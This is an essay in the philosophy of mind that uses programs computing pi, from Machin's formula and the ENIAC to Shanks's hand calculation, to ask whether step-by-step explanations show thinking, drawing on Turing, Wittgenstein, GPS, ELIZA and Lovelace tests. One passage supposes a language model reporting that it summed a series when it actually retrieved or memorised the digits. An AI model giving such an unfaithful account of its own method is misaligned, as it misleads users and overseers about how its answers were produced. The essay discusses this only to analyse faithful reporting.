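# Does a Step-by-Step Explanation Show That a Program Is Thinking?

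## A program that computes pi and reports every step

Some computer programs print each operation as they carry it out, along with the numbers used and the result. A person who could give such an account of a calculation would normally get credit for having thought it through. Whether a program deserves the same credit is a question in the philosophy of mind, which studies what minds are and which things have them. It is part of the larger question "Can machines think?", which the mathematician Alan Turing posed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

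Pi, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, is a convenient example. Its digits begin 3.14159 and never end, but exact methods can produce as many of them as anyone wants, so nobody disputes the right answer, and a patient reader can follow the program line by line. Machines have computed pi since 1949, when the US Army's ENIAC, an early electronic computer, calculated 2,037 digits in 70 hours, according to Wittenberg University's *The Eniac and Pi* (2013).

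### The arithmetic

The ENIAC's calculation rested on a formula that the English mathematician John Machin had used to get 100 digits by 1706:

pi = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239)

Here arctan(1/5) is the angle whose tangent is 1/5, measured in radians. Why the formula is true is a matter of adding angles, and nobody needs to know it to use the formula. What a calculator does need is a way to get an arctangent out of ordinary arithmetic, and an endless sum provides one:

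arctan(1/x) = 1/x − 1/(3x³) + 1/(5x⁵) − 1/(7x⁷) + …

Put 5 for x, multiply by 16, and the first four terms are 3.2, 0.0426667, 0.001024 and 0.0000293. Alternately subtracting and adding them, as the signs require, gives

3.2 − 0.0426667 + 0.001024 − 0.0000293 = 3.158328

One term is enough for the other arctangent, since 4/239 is 0.0167364. Subtracting it leaves 3.14159, with an error of about one millionth. The terms in the series for arctan(1/5) shrink quickly because each denominator is at least 25 times the last, even before the factors of 3, 5, 7 and so on are included. Without Machin's trick, the same series applied directly to pi needs about five billion terms to give ten correct digits.

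A recipe like this is an algorithm. Logicians use a stricter term, "effective method", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists four conditions for one. The method has a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes a mistake; a human being could carry it out with only paper and pencil; and it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person. "Divide the last figure by 25 and drop the remainder" could be an instruction in such a method, but "Look for a promising shortcut" could not. The person with the pencil may have plenty of insight, as long as the method doesn't require it.

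Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, keeps a small pi program of this sort among its source code, with notes on how it works. To avoid decimals, the program multiplies everything by a large power of ten at the start, then does whole-number division until the number it is dividing reaches zero. A short run with a multiplier of ten million goes as follows.

| Step | Current figure | Divide by | Term | Running total |
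|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000,000 | 1 | +32,000,000 | 32,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,280,000 | 3 | −426,666 | 31,573,334 |
| 3 | 51,200 | 5 | +10,240 | 31,583,574 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 7 | −292 | 31,583,282 |
| 5 | 81 | 9 | +9 | 31,583,291 |
| 6 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 31,583,291 |
| 7 | 167,364 | 1 | −167,364 | 31,415,927 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 31,415,927 |

Steps 1 to 6 build up 16 arctan(1/5), and the current figure falls by a factor of 25 each time. Steps 7 and 8 subtract 4 arctan(1/239). The final total represents 3.1415927. Pi is 3.14159265, so the last digit should be 6. Dropping the remainders causes errors like this, and according to Mozilla's notes, the last two or three digits are usually wrong.

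### Four versions of the program

Imagine now four programs that all deliver these digits and differ in what else they print.

The silent program prints only the digits. In Stanford University's *Computing Pi in C*, Ben Lynn analyzes a real example, a 160-byte program by Dik T. Winter that prints the first 800 digits. Lynn reconstructs the mathematics behind it but admits he doesn't see what guarantees that each pass of the loop prints exactly four digits. Winter's code uses a different series from Machin's, so for a clean comparison, the silent program here is Machin's method with every print instruction removed except the last.

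The logging program does the same divisions in the same order and also prints the table above, one line at a time. Its output is an execution log, a record that a program prints as it runs, in which each step produces the line that describes it. Step 2, for instance, produces "1,280,000 divided by 3 is 426,666; total 31,573,334". Changing the multiplier to a hundred million would change the logged figures without anyone having to edit the wording.

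The scripted program calculates in the same way, but its programmer has written remarks for it in advance, such as "Now I consider the next term" or "This one is tiny, so I am nearly done". Computer scientists call this canned text. William Swartout discussed it in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), in connection with a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. His main complaint was that a programmer can change the code and the remarks separately, so nothing keeps them in agreement. If the programmer replaced the Machin loop with another method but forgot to update the remarks, the program would still print "Now I consider the next term" at regular intervals.

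Each line of a log is connected to the step it describes, unlike a line of a script, but a reader cannot see that connection from the words alone. The word "I" does not distinguish the two, because a logging program can use it as well. The old digitalis program generated some of its explanations from a record of what it had actually done for a particular patient, and its template put those in the first person ("I asked the user the status of myxedema").

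Both kinds of output are step reports, meaning accounts of what was done and in what order, whether or not they are true of the process. False ones are easy to make because many methods produce the same digits. *A Spigot Algorithm for the Digits of Pi* (Rabinowitz and Wagon, 1995) describes a method that uses no arctangents. It starts with a row of 2s, each in a column headed by a fraction. The calculator multiplies every entry by 10 and then works from right to left. It divides each entry by the denominator of its column's fraction, leaves the remainder in place, multiplies the quotient by the numerator and carries the product one column to the left. For example, a 20 in the column headed 9/19 leaves a remainder of 1 and carries 9 to the left. At the end of the row, the tens digit of the leftmost entry is the next digit of pi, apart from an occasional correction when a carry overflows.

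Suppose somebody runs that method and attaches the Machin table to the printout. The leading digits are right, and so is every line of arithmetic in the table. But the table is false as a step report, because the program performed none of those divisions. A step report is faithful when it correctly describes the process that produced the answer.

The last of the four, the narrating model, is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. If someone asks it for eight digits of pi and an account of how it found them, it might output 3.1415926 and a sentence stating that it expanded two arctangents and subtracted. It may have done something like that. But those digits appear in many documents, so it could also have reproduced them from its training, copied them from a page it looked up, or written a Machin program, had a computer run it and passed on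 the result. It could produce the same sentence in every case.

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) describes an early experiment in which researchers gave a language model the first hundred decimals of pi and let it continue, once on its own and once with access to a store of text. With the store, the model received passages containing further digits and continued correctly. Without it, the model kept the same layout of grouped digits, but the digits were not those of pi. The model is old, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do. It does show a model getting digits by looking them up, a method the other three programs don't have. Looking digits up is a good way to get them, but a program that did this and reported "I summed the series" would be describing its method falsely.

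Timing is a further complication with language models, because they produce text a small piece at a time, and each new piece depends on the text so far, including what the model itself has written. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer, such as "16/5 is 3.2; subtract 0.0426667", and so on down to "so pi is about 3.14159". A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Given the same request, it might work through all eight rows of the table, flag the last digit as doubtful and redo the sum with a larger multiplier before answering.

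A written step can help produce an answer only if it comes before the answer and a later step reads it. The logging program's table does not contribute to its answer, because no later step reads what an earlier step printed. The ENIAC, by contrast, could hold only 200 digits inside the machine, a tenth of what it needed, so it punched intermediate results onto cards and read them back in, which is the main reason the run took 70 hours. Collected together, the cards would have formed a record of the calculation, and the machine could not have finished it without them.

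### Steps and reasons

So far the reports describe which steps the program took. An explanation of reasons would cover why the steps are right or why they were chosen. For example, the log has "divide by 3" in step 2 and "divide by 5" in step 3, but it doesn't include the reason, which is that the arctangent series has the odd numbers in its denominators.

Swartout encountered this gap when working with doctors. The digitalis program could report that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75 because a patient's calcium was high, but not why high calcium calls for a smaller dose. The reason is that calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. The programmer had used this fact to write the code, but the code could run without it. Swartout compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

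Richard Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, drew finer distinctions between explanations, using the example of a program that diagnoses a car stalled by a clogged fuel filter. The program might cite the rule it applied, that a spluttering engine may mean a bad filter. It might explain its strategy, that it checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there. Or it might give the cause, that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. For pi, the equivalents would be a row of the table, a remark that Machin's formula is a good choice because its terms shrink fast, and a proof of the formula. The row only reports a step, while the remark gives a reason for choosing the method and the proof shows why it is correct.

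Ordinary programs can still provide reasons. Swartout built a system called XPLAIN, in which one program wrote the medical program from stated facts and principles and recorded how it had done so. The medical program could then use that record to justify its advice. A programmer could also write a proof of Machin's formula into the pi program, to be printed after the last digit. Text that explains reasons, like a step report, can be produced in several ways.

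Readers do seem to want an explanation. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson showed twenty practising auditors the output of a simulated auditing program with different types of explanation. Justifications changed the auditors' attitudes more than traces of the steps or descriptions of the strategy did. But the study measured acceptance, and a poor explanation can still win acceptance. Southwick worried that some explanations leave a user content with a conclusion but no better able to refute it. If a report makes people more inclined to believe that a program thinks, that is, at least to begin with, a fact about those people.

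### Evidence, definition and proof

Whether the inclination is justified depends on what the report is evidence of. Something is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evidence gives the examples of smoke, which is a sign of fire, and Koplik spots, small marks that are a sign of measles. A correct 3.14159 is poor evidence that a program uses Machin's formula, because the method with the row of 2s would give the same digits. Finding the figure 426,666 in the program's memory halfway through would be much better evidence, since a program using the other method would probably not hold it.

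Proof is the extreme case of evidence, which leaves no room for doubt. Few things outside mathematics meet that standard. Smoke, for example, is evidence of fire but doesn't prove it. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss a step report merely because it isn't proof.

In lecture notes from the 1930s that the Wittgenstein Project publishes, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished criteria from symptoms, using angina, a throat infection, as his example. If medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a certain bacillus, then finding the bacillus meets the criterion, and it makes no sense to ask whether a patient with that inflammation has angina. A sore throat is a symptom, which doctors treat as a sign of angina because experience has shown that it tends to occur with the bacillus. If somebody defined thinking as producing a correct step report, the logging program would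 think by definition and there would be nothing left to investigate, but that person would only have decided how to use a word.

The report is more interesting as a symptom of thinking, but also easier to challenge. Koplik spots help a doctor only if she knows that they go with measles, and doctors learned that from patients. We have learned how explanations relate to thinking almost entirely from other people, so the connection may not hold for something that may have produced its explanation in a quite different way, as the scripted program plainly did.

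Wittgenstein added that doctors often use the name of a disease without ever deciding which signs define it and which merely accompany it, and he saw no great harm in that. People surely use the word "thinking" the same way. Turing distrusted attempts to define it from common usage because they would turn his question into one for a Gallup poll. Still, a symptom must indicate something, and anyone who says the pi program thinks should be able to say roughly what it would lack if it didn't.

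The program's report raises two questions. The first is whether it is good evidence that the program is thinking. The second is whether it can replace something further that thinking may require. Philosophers have proposed several such requirements, such as a grasp of why the steps are right, symbols that mean something to the program itself, and consciousness. The two questions can have different answers. Just as smoke is good evidence of a fire but can't heat a room in its place, a report might be a good sign that a program grasps its reasons but be unable to substitute for that grasp if it is absent.

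The silent program and the logging program carry out the same divisions on the same numbers and differ only in what they print. If only the logging program thinks, the printing must make the difference. Otherwise, either both programs think or neither does, and deciding which requires examining the calculation they share.

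## Whether carrying out the steps is already thinking

People did this calculation long before machines did. "Computer" used to mean a person skilled in arithmetic, and one of the best in Victorian England was William Shanks, who ran a boarding school. He began work on pi in 1850 and, working on and off for more than twenty years, published 707 decimal places that he had calculated by hand with Machin's formula. If Shanks was thinking whenever he did a division, there is some reason to say that a machine doing the same division is thinking too.

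### Shanks and the human computer

In *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (American Scientist, 2014), Brian Hayes reconstructs how Shanks calculated pi by hand. For arctan(1/5) alone, Shanks evaluated 506 terms to 709 decimal places each. Writing out just the positive terms as a single sum would have taken a sheet of paper two metres wide and a metre high. According to *William Shanks*, a biography on the history of mathematics website MacTutor, he calculated new digits all morning and checked them all afternoon. He had wanted a project that would fill his spare time without subjecting him to "great tension of thought", as he put it in his book about it.

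Shanks's digits of pi go wrong at the 528th decimal place. Nobody noticed until 1945, when D. F. Ferguson recalculated pi with a different formula. In *A New Approximation to π* (Ferguson, Smith and Wrench, 1947), he traced the error to a single term, 1/(497 × 5⁴⁹⁷). Where its digits should run 0080482897, Shanks left out a zero and wrote 0084828973, which moved every later digit one place to the left. Hayes points out that the digits of this term repeat in a cycle of 210, so Shanks only had to copy digits he already had to extend it. He probably missed the zero while copying.

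Thinking is easy to find in the project as a whole. Shanks chose a formula and organised an enormous quantity of figures, and Hayes is sure he also took shortcuts. One early term comes to 0.000000056888…, and anyone who sees that the 8s repeat for ever can stop dividing and fill in the rest of the line. The single steps are harder to judge. Dividing by 25 takes attention, but a practised man may be able to do it while half thinking about something else, and copying takes even less attention. Perhaps Shanks was thinking all morning only in the sense that he was engaged in a task he understood, and a machine that reproduced his divisions would not necessarily reproduce that.

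The checks in Ferguson's routine, where one might look for the thinking instead, were also fixed steps. They made up three of its five operations. For example, he found each power of 1/4 by dividing the previous one in his series by 16, then multiplied the result by 4,096 and compared it with a power he had found three rounds earlier. After copying a term, he multiplied the copy by the number he had just divided by, which would have exposed a missing zero. A programmer could add all three checks to the pi program in a few lines.

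Turing analysed this kind of work in 1936, before there were electronic computers. In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing wanted to show that no general procedure can decide which logical formulas are provable (the problem named in the title), and for that he needed an exact account of what a person can do by following a procedure. He imagined a human computer, a person who calculates by fixed rules with pencil and paper. The paper is a long strip divided into squares. Turing then made these assumptions:

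- The person uses a finite stock of symbols, because with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
- He can take in only so many squares at a glance. Nobody can see immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- He has a finite number of "states of mind" that matter to the work, since otherwise some of these would be too alike as well.
- In one simple step he changes at most one symbol or shifts his gaze a limited distance, and he may pass into a new state of mind.
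- His present state of mind and the symbols in view determine what he does next and which state he enters.

Once the work has this form, a machine can do it. It needs one internal setting for each state of mind and a rule for each combination of setting and symbols. It will then write the same symbols as the person, in the same order.

Turing went on to show that a written note could replace the "state of mind", so the phrase doesn't concede that calculating takes a mind. The person could stop after every step, go away and forget the work, as long as he left a note explaining how to continue. For the pi calculation, a note might read: "The current figure is 51,200 and the divisor is 5. Add the quotient to the total, divide the current figure by 25, and change the divisor to 7." (Turing's own steps are smaller.) A different clerk could carry out each step, and the digits would be right even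 if none of the clerks had heard of pi.

Turing's argument therefore shows that a machine can compute any number that such a person can. To prove this, Turing needed to consider only the features of the person's mind that affect what the person writes. Shanks was presumably bored at times, and he knew that he was measuring a circle, but neither fact appears in the note because the next digit doesn't depend on it. People who accept the proof can still disagree about whether Turing left out anything important. Those who believe that thinking consists of the steps will say he didn't, while those who believe that it consists partly of understanding what the steps are for will say he left out the main thing.

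The logician Kurt Gödel still thought that Turing had underestimated the mind. Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, quotes his objection that the mind constantly develops with use. We come to understand abstract terms more precisely and acquire new ones, so the number of distinct states of mind might grow without limit. This may matter for somebody inventing new axioms for set theory, but it has little bearing on Shanks, who needed no new concepts to get from the 527th digit to the 528th.

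### Does a calculating machine calculate?

Wittgenstein approached the question through the words people use, and some of his remarks make it sound as though carrying out the steps is enough for thinking. In the lecture notes known as the *Blue Book*, he said that thinking is essentially "the activity of operating with signs". The hand performs this activity when we think by writing, and the mouth and larynx perform it when we think aloud. He could name no agent that performs it when we think by imagining signs or pictures, and he warned that saying the mind thinks in such cases is using a metaphor. On this view, Shanks was thinking when he wrote the figures down in the right way, even if no private mental event accompanied each division.

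In the same notes, Wittgenstein says the sentence "A machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical. That would apply to the pi program, even though it also operates with signs and so might seem to qualify as thinking. Nyiri, in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, quotes Wittgenstein's comparison with asking whether the number 3 has a colour. He thought a better machine would not remove the difficulty, which lay in how the word "think" works.

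The two remarks fit together if "operating with signs" means more than moving marks around. Wittgenstein held that a sign on its own is dead and that its use gives it life. He applied this to arithmetic in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, where he asked, "Does a calculating machine calculate?" He imagined one that had come into existence by accident. An animal walks over the keys, and the machine shows the product of 25 and 20. The display is correct, but it is odd to say that anyone or anything has worked out a multiplication.

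Wittgenstein then said that mathematical signs must also be employed "in mufti", or civilian clothes, meaning outside mathematics. The numeral 25 belongs to mathematics because people also use it to count chairs and pay bills. Without such uses, arithmetic would be a game played with marks. Shanks easily meets this condition because he used the same ten numerals to count his pupils, even though nobody had a practical use for his 500th digit. The pi program's numerals also have a use outside mathematics when an engineer takes 3.1416 from the printout to work out the length of a steel band, but the engineer is the one using them. A stricter reader of Wittgenstein will want the program to use the numerals itself, and will conclude that it calculates only as Shanks's pencil did. Whether or not the program must use them itself, a longer log would make no difference, since it would only add numerals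 of the same kind.

Wittgenstein also distinguished calculations from experiments, and argued about this with Turing, who attended his Cambridge lectures in 1939. Turing suggested that the two are alike because in both "one wants to see what will happen in the end." Wittgenstein replied that the rules of a calculation already determine the right result, whereas an experiment has no wrong result of that kind. Shanks's missing zero was a mistake because he was trying to follow a rule and failed. If a machine drops a zero because of a worn part, it has done what parts in that condition make it do. People call the result wrong because they are using the machine to calculate.

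About eight years after those lectures, Wittgenstein wrote of Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate." He was describing the mathematics of 1936, in which Turing started from a person with a pencil and defined an abstract machine that describes what that person does. The logician Robin Gandy observed, in a passage that Lupacchini quotes, that Turing's analysis makes no reference to calculating machines. It does not follow that a metal machine built to the same description is a person calculating. Wittgenstein's other remarks suggest that the description leaves out the life around the calculation.

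### Judging by the answers

By 1950 Turing had real machines to discuss, and he proposed to judge them by their replies. In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if interrogators guess wrong as often as they do in a similar game in which a man pretends to be a woman. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the answer given is 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721.

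Slips like that can help a machine, and an execution log would usually hurt it. A player who replied within a second with eight flawless rows of division would reveal that it was a machine. The machine may offer an account of its steps if asked, but in the game that account counts only as another answer. A scripted remark that sounds human would do better than a true line from the log. The silent, logging and scripted programs fail anyway, because they can answer questions only about pi. Only the narrating model, which can converse, has a chance.

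Turing discussed a variant of the test on BBC radio with the mathematician Max Newman, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/6*, a copy of the script, dates the broadcasts to 14 and 23 January 1952. In this variant, a jury asks the questions and has to judge by the answers, and its members must not be experts on machines. In the transcript printed in *The Essential Turing* (2004), edited by Jack Copeland, Newman describes a program that finds trains from London to Manchester by testing every train in the timetable. He calls this a dull, plodding method, but adds that if he has understood the test, "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the method".

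If that is the standard, a record of the inner steps is irrelevant, because the program gets the same credit whether its method is clever or stupid. This standard is attractive because it is roughly how people treat each other. Shanks's neighbours didn't inspect his brain before crediting him with thought. But neighbours know a good deal about adults, including that an adult who says "I divided by 25" has usually done so. A jury that isn't allowed to look inside the machine has no similar knowledge of it.

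The philosopher James Moor argued instead that if a machine passed a rigorous version of the test, we would have good inductive grounds for attributing thinking to it. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) sets out his reasoning. Moor said that we believe other people think because thinking is part of the theory we use to explain what they do, and that theory includes inner processes that handle information. We could come to believe the same of a computer in the same way. On this account, good answers are evidence of thinking, and other evidence can count too. A faithful log would be relevant because it describes the processes that the answers are supposed to be evidence for. It might also count against the machine, for example by showing that every answer came from a stored list.

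Proudfoot rejects both readings of Turing. If he had meant that thinking is just a kind of behaviour, she argues, he could have given the machine a set of tasks instead of testing whether it fools an interrogator, who may simply be gullible. She cites two remarks against Moor's reading. One is Newman's, which Turing accepted, and the other is Turing's comment in the same discussion that people dismiss a process as "donkey-work" once they can see how it operates. She thinks Turing treated intelligence somewhat as philosophers treat colour. A computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game, just as a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions.

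Her objection about gullible interrogators is serious for anyone who wants to define thinking by the game, since a definition can't depend on who happens to be asking the questions. It is less serious for Moor, who needs only evidence, because evidence can be good even though some judges are easily fooled. The objection from Newman's remark concerns what Turing intended, but people can use the outcome of the game as Moor suggests even if Turing didn't intend it. If Proudfoot's own account is right, a step report could help a machine qualify as intelligent by impressing the interrogator, and a false report could do this as well as a true one.

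Newman's own test was more demanding. Towards the end of the broadcast, he suggested that machines will have begun to think when one can solve a mathematical problem for which no effective method exists. The pi program fails this test because it follows an effective method. Most of what Shanks did at his desk fails too, which suggests that the test identifies a higher grade of thinking rather than the point where thinking begins.

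### Matching the steps

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program meant to solve problems the way people do. It compared its current state with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If it couldn't apply the operation yet, making the operation possible became a new goal. As it ran, GPS printed an execution log of its goals and results.

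Newell and Simon compared one of these traces with a human record in *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961). They gave a student a problem in symbolic logic and asked him to talk aloud while he worked. He had to turn one expression into another with a fixed set of rules:

start: (R ⊃ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q)

goal: ~(~Q · P)

The horseshoe ⊃ means "if … then", the dot means "and", and the tilde ~ means "not". A person could solve the problem without knowing this, by treating the expressions as patterns. The student named a rule, and the experimenter wrote out the result. Newell and Simon then set the student's words beside the GPS trace for the same problem. Three of the rules matter here. Rule 8 keeps one half of an "and" expression and discards the other. Rule 6 replaces a horseshoe with "or" and changes the sign of the letter in front of it. It also works in reverse. Rule 7 pulls out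 a part that the two halves share.

| Stage | The student | GPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considers rule 8, but rejects it because he would lose either P or Q | Tries rule 8 on each half, and rejects each result because P or Q is missing |
| 2 | Wants to get rid of the horseshoes, proposes rule 6 for both halves, and then mentions rule 7 | Sets rule 7 as a goal, and to make it possible applies rule 6 to the left half and then the right |
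| 3 | Sees that rule 7 almost fits, but that one R has the wrong sign | Finds the same obstacle |
| 4 | Decides he should have used rule 6 on the left half only, and goes back | Applies rule 6 to the right half again, in reverse |

The student and the program considered the same rules in nearly the same order, and both rejected rule 8 for the same reason. They differed slightly at the second stage, where the student handled the two halves together and spoke of the horseshoes before he mentioned rule 7. They differed more at the fourth stage, where the student looked back at an earlier move and corrected it. Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in their program corresponded to this. Yet both ended that stage with the same expression, (~R ∨ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q), in which ∨ means "or", so comparing only those expressions would not have revealed the difference.

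This kind of comparison makes a log useful as evidence of thinking. If thinking is a process, and the log shows that a program goes through the same process as a thinking person, there is good reason to say the program is thinking. The argument also assumes that the student's words are a fair record of what went on in his head, which is a separate question.

Wolfe Mays, a philosopher who worked at Manchester with Turing, had already raised an objection that applies to such programs. His *Can Machines Think?* (1952) replied to Turing's statement that digital computers can mimic a human computer very closely. Mays divided Turing's method for arranging this into three stages: asking the person how he does the calculation, coding his answer as instructions in 1s and 0s, and inserting the program into the machine. He concluded that the machine mimics the person in the same way that a pianola,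 a piano that plays itself from a punched paper roll, mimics a pianist. To mimic somebody is to imitate them on purpose, and neither device has a purpose, so at most their behaviour is similar to a person's.

Mays did not think that right answers could make up for this. A man may pick the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin into the racing page, but nobody would credit him with having studied the horses. Mays wrote that what matters is "not what it does, but how it does it". GPS partly met that demand, since Newell and Simon compared the steps as well as the solutions. But they had developed the program partly by studying what students said while solving such problems, so some resemblance to a student's account was to be expected. The match would be more impressive if it held for people and problems they had not used to design the program.

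However, the human origin of a machine's steps does not show that it isn't thinking. If using somebody else's steps ruled out thinking, few people would ever think while doing arithmetic. Shanks also got his method from other people. His first teacher, William Rutherford, gave him his "earliest lessons in numbers", and Machin supplied the formula. The pianola comparison is also looser than Mays allowed, because a paper roll contains every note in advance, while GPS contained rules for choosing a move and could work on expressions that its programmers had never seen. Newman described an even clearer case on the radio. A chess program tries moves at random until it finds one that forces mate, which its programmer never knew, and then rewrites its instructions to play that move at once in future.

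Mays had a stronger point when he wrote that such machines think only "by proxy", because people turn the problem into symbols beforehand and interpret the symbols that come out. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of artificial intelligence, made a similar objection to GPS in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that the hard part of many problems is seeing which features matter, and that the programmers had done this before the program ran. They had told GPS what kinds of difference to look for and which to deal with first, while the student had to work that out for himself.

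Dreyfus also thought the mismatch at the fourth stage counted against the whole theory. A program is a set of exact rules, so in his view a theory that people think by following those rules could not be right overall but wrong in places. This seems too strict. A theory can describe one part of a process correctly and omit another, and a later version of GPS could have included a routine for revising earlier moves. But if programmers add a routine every time a student does something unexpected, the match will improve whether or not the program works as the student does. A single student on a single problem, with an admitted gap in the middle, is also a small basis for a claim about human thought.

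The pi program's steps would match Shanks's much more closely than GPS's matched the student's. Apart from Shanks's slips and shortcuts, the two would agree on thousands of divisions in a row. But we could conclude less from this agreement, because Machin's method leaves almost nothing to choose. Anyone or anything that carries it out correctly has to go through the same figures, whether attentively, absent-mindedly or without a mind. The student could have tried many other rules, and GPS partly reproduced his choices.

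## Whether a fully explained process can still be thinking

Newell and Simon treated a matching record of steps as a reason to say that a program thinks. Other people find no thinking in the same kind of record, because they can see what each step does and why the next one follows. If they are right, every line the logging program prints is evidence that it isn't thinking, and the silent program seems cleverer only because it shows less of its process.

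Joseph Weizenbaum described this reaction in his 1966 paper on ELIZA, an early program that held typed conversations. ELIZA searched a person's sentence for keywords and rearranged it into a reply, so "I am unhappy" might come back as a question about being unhappy. Weizenbaum wrote that a program's magic crumbles once somebody explains its workings plainly enough. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. He hoped readers would do this with ELIZA, because some users had been hard to convince that it wasn't human.

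Someone who read an explanation of ELIZA and concluded that it wasn't thinking would be right, because the explanation reveals a trick. ELIZA could ask about someone's mother using little more than a note that the word "mother" belongs with "family". But if a full explanation were enough to show that a process isn't thinking, this would also apply to processes whose explanations reveal no trick.

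### An "emotional concept"

Turing ended *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, with a section headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

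Turing had tried something like this with chess. A poor player, C, exchanges moves with an opponent in another room, who is either another poor player or a person following written rules. Turing said C may find it hard to tell which, and that playing against such rules feels like pitting one's wits against "something alive". The person following the rules presumably has no such feeling.

Turing went further in his 1952 radio remark about "donkey-work", which Wheeler (2020) quotes at length in *Deceptive Appearances*. Turing said that one might be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". Making a thinking machine would then mean making one that does interesting things without our quite knowing how. He put this tentatively ("if this is right"), and by "donkey-work" he meant cause and effect in the brain, so the remark applies to people as much as to machines.

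Turing may only have been describing a habit. The philosopher Peter Millican reads the 1948 passage as a warning against prejudice in judging machines. Proudfoot thinks Turing was saying what intelligence is. On her reading, intelligence is like colour in being a response-dependent concept, which means that whether it applies depends partly on how suitable judges respond. Her full schema is that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.

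The "if" in the schema is not "only if", so a machine that fails the game may still think. The phrase "in the actual world" excludes an imaginary machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation, because it would be too large to exist. The word "average" excludes experts on machines, who are the people most likely to have found out the rules.

Proudfoot's later paper, *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), responds to the objection that this makes thinking depend on the observer. It argues that the game specifies both the judge and the conditions. The interrogator questions a person and a machine side by side, so a tendency to see minds everywhere should affect both verdicts equally. Judges may also be biased against seeing minds. In early rounds of the Loebner contest, a competition for conversational programs, they were so anxious not to be fooled that they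 would rather risk mistaking a human for a machine.

On Proudfoot's reading, a fully explained machine can still be thinking, but anyone who has read the explanation is disqualified from judging whether it is. Wheeler finds this uncomfortable. If an expert who knows the program says it isn't intelligent and the average interrogator says it is, the expert is wrong, but apparently only because she disagrees with someone who knows less.

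Wheeler proposes a different kind of response-dependence, using the example of water. People first picked out water by how it looks, feels and tastes, and those responses settled what the word referred to. Chemists then found that this substance was H₂O, and its chemical composition now decides difficult cases. A liquid that only looked and tasted like water would not be water, just as fool's gold is not gold. In the same way, an interrogator would provisionally judge a machine to be intelligent, but the way it processes information would settle whether it is. An expert's explanation could therefore overturn the interrogator's verdict, though the expert could also be mistaken about what intelligence requires.

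Whatever Turing meant, Wheeler's account gives explanations a more sensible role, but it leaves open what kind of processing would qualify as thinking. Chemists could analyse liquid that everyone agreed was water, but the agreed examples of thinking are people, and nobody knows in comparable detail how people process information when they think.

### A test that requires ignorance

Where Proudfoot's schema keeps experts off the panel, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), made the machine's own designer the judge. They complained that people who build programs for Turing's game know very well that they have only tried to fool somebody. They named their alternative after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to "originate anything". As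 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sets it out, an artificial agent A, designed by a human H, passes just in case:

1. A produces an output O.
2. A produces O through processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. Neither H, nor anyone with H's knowledge and resources, can explain from A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions how A produced O.

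The logging program fails the third condition because its programmer can account for every digit. Winter's 160-byte program also fails it, assuming Winter understood the program. The test depends on what the designer could explain, so Lynn's puzzlement about the four digits doesn't matter, and the verdict doesn't change with each new reader.

*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that nothing can pass the original Lovelace Test. Anyone able to build the system could, given enough time, explain what it did, and even if the system learns, one could work out what data the output required. The point about data is weaker than it looks, because knowing what a program learned from doesn't explain how it used what it learned, just as a list of Shanks's schoolbooks would not explain how he divides.

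The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the third condition doesn't say how detailed an explanation must be. Nobody can explain in complete detail why a long program printed 3.16 rather than 3.17. If a sketch counts as an explanation (the computer took an input, processed it and produced an output), then people fail too, because a similar sketch fits them. The test works only if there is a level of detail at which people pass and machines don't, and nothing in the test gives a reason to expect one.

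Riedl's own version drops the condition, so a machine's score doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain how it produces its output. An evaluator asks for a story, such as one in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat, and adds requirements until the machine fails. No story generator could pass in 2014, but language models now write such stories routinely.

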